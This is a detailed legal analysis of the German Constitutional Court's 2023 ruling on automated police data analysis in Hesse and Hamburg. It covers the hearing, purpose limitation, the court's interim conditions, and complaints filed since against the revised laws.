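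They conceded that the phrase had some effect. If officers apply it to each analysis, they cannot start the software at random and wait for it to produce suspicions. Even then, the phrase requires little more than an investigative lead. The word "justified" added nothing, since the ministry itself said that it did not oblige officers to give written reasons.

The ministry also described a narrower practice. Officers first needed facts suggesting that somebody had already committed an offence from the catalogue, and then had to conclude that similar offences would follow. This suits serial crimes. After one cash machine explosion, for example, it may be reasonable to expect another.

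The practice comes closer to a real threshold than anything in the text of Section 25a, but how close depends on the second step. Officers are judging an individual case if they examine the particular explosion and find signs that the same gang will continue, but they are relying on general experience if they merely assume that cash machine gangs always continue. The ministry's account supported both readings, and the police had published nothing that would have allowed the judges to find out more.

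The ministry also reasoned that any of the data in the platform might help, so all of them were suitable for every analysis. This weakened the practice further, because the police may use only data that can contribute to the purpose of the particular search.

The police did not try to establish an identifiable danger. They could expect another explosion without knowing anything about the people who would cause it. The court nevertheless thought the Hessian approach could be the starting point for a law that is constitutional, if the legislature wrote the approach into the statute and restricted the data and methods.

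The states also argued that the court had accepted an "individual case" requirement in earlier rulings. It had, but in those rulings the requirement supplemented another condition or the measure was less intrusive. For example, the clause on preventing terrorism that survived the 2020 anti-terror case also requires facts indicating that somebody intends to commit a terrorist offence. The court reads the clause as requiring an identifiable danger before the authorities may use the data.

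Hamburg could have had a better defence if a general rule in another section of its police data law had applied to Section 49. That rule allows the processing of personal data to prevent crime only if there are factual indications that the person concerned will commit offences. The judges considered whether it might also limit Section 49, but Hamburg had designed Section 49 as a special provision exempt from the rule, and confirmed this at the hearing. Hamburg was therefore asking the court to read into the phrase "individual cases" a condition much like the one it had left out.

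The objection to preparatory offences also succeeded. A legislature may refer to such offences, but it must also require an identifiable or concrete danger to the interest that the offence protects. A person about to commit a preparatory offence may already endanger somebody's life, but does not necessarily do so. The court did not decide whether the other offences in the catalogue were serious enough.

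Finally, both police laws define crime prevention so broadly that it includes preparing for the prosecution of future crimes. This second purpose required no danger either, so the police could analyse data merely because the results might one day help detectives. Hamburg denied that Section 49 went so far, but the definition in its own law was clear.

### Void in Hamburg, provisionally valid in Hesse

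An unconstitutional provision is normally void. The court may instead declare it incompatible with the Basic Law and keep it in force for a limited time if voiding it immediately would endanger exceptionally important public interests and people can be expected to bear the interference in the meantime.

The judges made this exception for Hesse, where the police had regularly used the crime-prevention alternative, thousands of times in all, and had so far not exploited its most far-reaching possibilities. The exception exists to prevent a sudden gap in police work. Hamburg had never used its own version and had not shown that it meant to in the short or medium term, so that version became void at once.

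The Hessian provision remained in force until the legislature replaced it, and no later than 30 September 2023. Until then the police had to meet these conditions:

- Specific facts had to support the suspicion that somebody had committed a particularly serious offence under Section 100b(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure, the catalogue for secret remote searches of computers.
- The circumstances of that case had to suggest that similar offences would follow and endanger life, limb, or the existence or security of the Federation or a state.
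- Officers had to explain in writing, in their own words, why these conditions were met and why the data they used were specifically suited to preventing the expected offence.
- They had to ensure that the analysis contained no information from bugged homes, remote searches, telecommunications surveillance, telephone traffic data, longer-term observation, undercover officers, informants or similarly serious intrusions.

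The first two conditions follow the practice the ministry had described, but with a stricter catalogue. They do not require the police to know who will commit the next offence, so for a few months the court accepted less than a full identifiable danger, but it required written reasons and excluded the most sensitive data. The last condition was probably the hardest to meet. Everyone who addressed the point at the hearing agreed that the police could not label data by origin in ComVor.

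The conditions bound the police because the operative part of the judgment has the force of law, as recorded in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2023), a notice in the federal law gazette of 14 March. The judges added that the interim rules did not prejudge what the Hessian parliament might enact. The parliament revised Section 25a that year, and Singelnstein (2024) challenged the revised version in a new complaint, *Verfassungsbeschwerde*.

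The court rejected the remaining claims in both complaints, and it ordered each state to pay two-thirds of the complainants' necessary expenses.

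## The hearing of 20 December 2022 and the objections the court did not examine

Besides objecting to the low threshold, the complainants argued that the two laws did not stop the police from using data for unrelated purposes, and that people had no way to find out about an analysis or challenge it. The judges asked about some of this at the hearing but declined to decide it in the judgment.

### How the cases narrowed

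Both complaints originally challenged a wider range of surveillance powers. The Hessian complainants filed further briefs on 10 May 2021 and 23 September 2022, and the Hamburg complainants did so on 21 December 2020 and 5 September 2022. In the last Hessian brief, Singelnstein noted that the State Chancellery itself now considered several of the state's intelligence powers unconstitutional, including phone tracking and the use of undercover agents.

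Singelnstein also withdrew the claims against Sections 15b and 15c of the police law, which allow the police to use spyware, and against two provisions of the intelligence law. He dropped an objection to the weak oversight of one power to pass on intelligence data. The complaint had not dealt closely with related provisions, and he conceded that this might make the objection inadmissible under the April 2022 judgment on Bavaria's intelligence service. Five months later, the court declined to examine most of the complainants' objections to data analysis because of the same flaw.

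On 8 November 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court separated the intelligence-service claims, which left only Section 25a and Section 49 for the hearing. In July 2024 the court found several Hessian powers to collect and pass on intelligence data unconstitutional, according to the Humanistische Union's *Hessisches Verfassungsschutzgesetz in Teilen verfassungswidrig*. The Hessische Landesregierung's replacement bill, *Gesetz zur Änderung verfassungsschutzrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), gives 31 December 2025 as the last day the old rules could apply. GFF lists the Hamburg case as completed but gives no outcome for the spyware claim.

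### In the courtroom

Eight judges heard both cases together in Karlsruhe. Besides the complainants and the two state governments, four outside experts spoke: the data protection commissioners of Hesse, Hamburg and the Federation, and Constanze Kurz for the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), an association of hackers. In its written opinion, the CCC argued that the software creates new data by linking and weighting existing data. It also thought that even a single manual search affects everyone in the combined database, because nobody can meaningfully limit whose records the software processes.

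Hesse's interior ministry told the court that the police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year, six out of seven of them for crime prevention. That is fewer than seven cases a year for each of the 2,099 people with access, so most of them can't have relied on the platform daily. DW's *Germany* (2022), the German broadcaster's report on the hearing, describes the 14,000 as searches, but the ministry spoke of cases. If one case can include many searches, the police searched far more often than that.

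A Hessian official gave an example from a cash machine robbery. After arresting a suspect, the police used hessenDATA to analyse his vehicle's navigation device and found that the device had been near other robberies. Section 25a allows analysis only to prevent crimes or avert dangers, and the police in the example were solving past crimes. Although the search resembles ordinary detective work, since it starts from one suspect and one device, it fits the provision only if the police also wanted to stop further robberies. Hesse's data protection commissioner had warned about this overlap between solving and preventing crimes.

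Peter Beuth, the Hessian interior minister, told the judges that the software used no artificial intelligence. He compared police work to a puzzle in which a threat can be identified only once all the pieces are together. This is a good argument for buying the software, but it is legally awkward because the complainants wanted the police to have an identifiable danger before they searched, and Beuth expected the search to reveal the danger. Simon Egbert, a sociologist at Bielefeld University who studies predictive policing, similarly told DW that the police must normally justify an intrusion in advance, but with hessenDATA they can tell only afterwards whether a search was justified.

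The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte also reports the assurance about artificial intelligence. It replied that the case concerned the laws, which speakers at the hearing repeatedly called "open to technology", and that the police could therefore at any time introduce technology they did not yet use. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht, Hamburg had similarly argued in its written defence that a legislature may keep police powers open to new technology. This argument is hard to reconcile with the city's claim that Section 49 excluded learning algorithms.

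Markus Thiel, a professor at the German Police University who represented Hamburg, told DW that the police needed information about a threat before they could use the software. The court disagreed, since the crime-prevention alternative required no such information.

Only the GFF's account describes the judges' questions in detail, and the GFF was not a neutral observer. It says the judges asked how anyone would monitor compliance with the phrase "justified individual cases" and saw too few limiting criteria in the law. They also asked how the police could respect purpose limitation when nobody marked where the data came from. The GFF took these questions as criticism of the laws. That reading is plausible because the judgment faulted Hesse's law on both points.

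### Purpose limitation and hypothetical recollection

Sebastian Friedrich, one of the journalists in the Hamburg case, sometimes attends far-right demonstrations undercover. According to *German Constitutional Court hears case on automated data analysis by the police*, an article first published in the newspaper *nd*, he feared that an automated analysis would make him look like part of the extreme right. Unlike his worry about spyware, this fear is relevant to Section 49. If an officer notes his name at a demonstration to keep the peace there, purpose limitation determines what else the police may do with the note.

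The Federal Constitutional Court had set out the rules in its 2016 judgment on the Federal Criminal Police Office, and it repeated them in 2023. Suppose that the police tap a man's phone to prevent a kidnapping and keep the transcripts. A year later, they come across some other remarks in them:

- One remark suggests that an acquaintance is planning another kidnapping. The same authority would use the data for the same task and to protect the same interest, so the purpose has not changed. The police may follow up the remark as a lead, even without an identifiable danger.
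- Another points to the culprit in an unsolved murder. Solving a past crime is a new purpose, so the police need a separate legal basis, and the use must pass the test of hypothetical recollection. Would the constitution allow them to collect the data again for the new purpose by a comparably intrusive method? A murder is serious enough to justify tapping a phone, and the remark is a specific lead, so they may use it.
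- A third concerns a stolen bicycle. The police could not tap a phone to find a bicycle, so they may not use the transcript for that either.

The test mainly compares how serious the old and new matters are. A specific lead is normally enough, even without the degree of danger or suspicion that the original measure required. The rules are stricter for information from a bugged home or a secret remote search of a computer. The police may use such information, even for the second kidnapping, only if there is again an urgent or sufficiently identifiable danger, as the original measure required.

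A detective with one file can apply these rules, but applying them is much harder when software combines thousands of records, because the permitted uses of each record depend on how the police obtained it. Any analysis of data that another authority originally collected counts as a change of purpose, even if the data are now in the police's own files.

The judges thought the police would probably need to label data to keep to these limits. Both states had introduced labelling duties, but with exemptions. Hesse's police law expressly allowed officers to use data from ComVor, the case-handling system, beyond its original purpose.

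At the hearing, the Hessian interior ministry said that data that had entered police files under a restrictive rule of the Code of Criminal Procedure remained subject to that rule when analysed. Purpose limitation requires this, but an officer can hardly apply the rule without knowing which records it covers. The federal commissioner doubted that the police could keep different purposes apart in practice. Hamburg's commissioner expected technical difficulties if the software had to apply a different threshold to each database.

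The complainants objected that the laws lacked provisions for applying these limits. They also relied on the inviolability of the home and the secrecy of telecommunications, because an analysis could include information from bugged homes and tapped phones. In the Hessian case they added the right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems, because the police might include data from remote searches.

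The court banned the use of the most sensitive of these data before there is an identifiable danger, which removes part of the problem. But it did not decide whether either law ensured purpose limitation, so the danger alternative stayed in force with that question unresolved.

### Safeguards for people who never hear of an analysis

The complainants also wanted safeguards to make up for the secrecy of the analysis. Hesse replied that its general police and data protection laws already contained them. The state's own data protection commissioner disagreed on nearly every point:

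| Safeguard | Complainants' objection | Hesse's reply | Hessian commissioner's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | no duty to inform people of an analysis | general notification duties apply | the duty for covert measures omits Section 25a |
| Access to one's data | no right of access in the provision | the general right of access applies | the right covers the source systems, not the results |
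| Logging | complete logging necessary | general logging duties apply | special police-law duties omit Section 25a, and the general log shows only the technical course of a search |
| Deletion | no specific limits | general duties apply, and hessenDATA has extensive deletion routines | no rule on how long the police may keep results |
| Supervision | judicial approval, or at least more powers for the commissioner | the commissioner can object, warn and order remedies | no power to order a temporary or permanent restriction of processing |

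Because of the gap in the right of access, a witness may learn that ComVor contains her address, but not that the software has linked her to a drug suspect. If searches required judicial approval, an independent person would decide whether an officer could run them. But at 14,000 cases a year, judges would have to decide about 38 a day, so stronger supervision may be the more practical demand.

Hamburg considered detailed safeguards unnecessary because it judged the interference to be moderate at most. The court rejected that view, so Hamburg's main reason for omitting further safeguards no longer holds. The city had required its government to report to the state parliament, but its data protection commissioner called for special rules on access and deletion and thought meaningful supervision was impossible under the existing law.

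The Hamburg complainants also argued that notification and a right to sue do little for a person if complex algorithms or partly autonomous systems link them to a crime and neither they nor the judge can find out why. The complainants therefore demanded that an independent body check the technology before the police use it and continuously afterwards. They also wanted provisions to secure a minimum quality of analysis.

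The federal commissioner supported their concern, since the technology of the time could not guarantee that machine learning results would be traceable. The court requires special procedural safeguards for learning systems, but it did not examine whether the two laws provided them.

### Why the court declined to decide

The court held all these objections inadmissible because the complainants had not adequately shown that a violation of their rights was possible. It found that they had mostly failed to explain in enough detail what the constitution required. The court said they should also have named the other relevant provisions, especially in state police and data protection law, discussed how far these reached, and examined why they did not already supply the missing safeguards. The objection that the laws protected interests of too little weight failed for the same reason.

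The requirement is sensible in principle. If a general law already obliges the police to delete or log data, Section 25a need not repeat it, and Hesse had cited more than a dozen such provisions. For notification in Hesse, though, the result seems harsh. In his last brief, Singelnstein had named the relevant provisions and explained why they did not cover Section 25a, and Hesse's commissioner had reached the same conclusion. The judges dealt with all the inadmissible objections in one paragraph and did not discuss Singelnstein's explanation.

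Singelnstein had spent much of his effort on a different obstacle, the rule that people must try the ordinary courts first. In the April 2022 judgment, the court had applied this rule to limits on notification in Bavaria's intelligence law. He argued that nobody could realistically bring such a case:

- If the authorities have not watched a person, they owe no notification.
- If they have watched and notified the person, there is no missing notification to complain about.
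- If they have watched the person and kept silent, the person doesn't know and has no reason to sue.

Somebody who sued on suspicion of secret surveillance could win only if the surveillance had taken place. More probably, the judges would dismiss the case as an abstract legal question. A preventive lawsuit would not help, because German administrative law does not let people sue in advance for a notification they might later be owed.

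Requests for access have a similar weakness. An authority may answer a request because it currently holds little or nothing sensitive about the person, and the person then has no refusal to challenge. Singelnstein asked the court to return to its earlier practice of reviewing secret powers together with the rules on notification.

His argument about the ordinary courts is persuasive, but it could not change the result, because the court rejected the objections for lack of explanation, not because the complainants should have sued elsewhere first. The court did not approve the laws on these points, so a better-argued complaint could raise them again.

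### The objections in later cases

Hesse amended Section 25a in 2023, and the GFF filed a new complaint in June 2024, again written by Singelnstein. Two of the six complainants, Franz Josef Hanke and Seda Başay-Yıldız, had taken part in the first case. GFF's *Hesse pushes the boundaries of big data analysis* summarises the objections. The complaint most clearly addresses the lack of supervision, as the new law does not require any data protection officer to monitor the analyses regularly. The GFF also objects that people cannot defend themselves against an analysis they know nothing about.

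This summary addresses purpose limitation only indirectly, in the criticism that the police may still include cell-tower data, ComVor records and the contents of seized phones and laptops. According to the GFF, even a person's request for access to the data the police hold about them can become part of a later analysis. The summary does not mention judicial approval, logging, deletion or independent technical checks. It adds the objection that the parliament left too many of the rules to the police, who can change them without public debate.

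In December 2024 the Hessian parliament removed a provision in the rules on data analysis that excluded artificial intelligence. According to Brock Müller Ziegenbein, the law firm representing the Greens in the state parliament, the governing parties introduced the change a week before the vote and refused a hearing on it. The new rule took effect on 2 February 2025. The change supports the complainants' view that a minister's assurance about current software offers no lasting protection, though it does not prove that the police now use artificial intelligence.

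In June 2025 the Greens asked the Hessian State Court, the state's constitutional court, to declare Section 25a void. They used abstract review of legislation, a procedure in which a parliamentary group need only doubt a law's validity, not show that the law affects its own rights. This avoids the question of whether someone can sue over a secret search.

The application challenges Section 25a as too vague and disproportionate, and has a separate part on the requirements for police use of artificial intelligence. It therefore comes closest to the Hamburg argument about complex algorithms, but it doesn't raise purpose limitation or notification as a separate ground against Section 25a. The State Court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

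The GFF filed its Bavarian complaint in July 2025 with the support of the CCC. It challenges Article 61a of the Bavarian Police Tasks Act, under which the police use VeRA, another platform built on Gotham. In its overview, the GFF emphasises the vast amounts of data and the inclusion of uninvolved people, and says that the police used the platform for at least a year without a legal basis. The overview does not list specific objections to notification, access or logging.

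Both GFF complaints are still pending before the Federal Constitutional Court. In *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, Bäuerle (2026) counted two complaints against the laws passed since the 2023 judgment. The GFF lawyer Franziska Görlitz described the Hessian and Bavarian cases in *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026), an interview with Constanze Kurz and Elina Eickstädt published on 1 December.

In February 2026, the court declined to hear another GFF complaint, against the police law of North Rhine-Westphalia, after the state had amended the law.

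Hesse's Palantir licence is due to expire in 2027, according to ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026). Changing supplier would not by itself settle either Hessian case, because both concern the law rather than the product.
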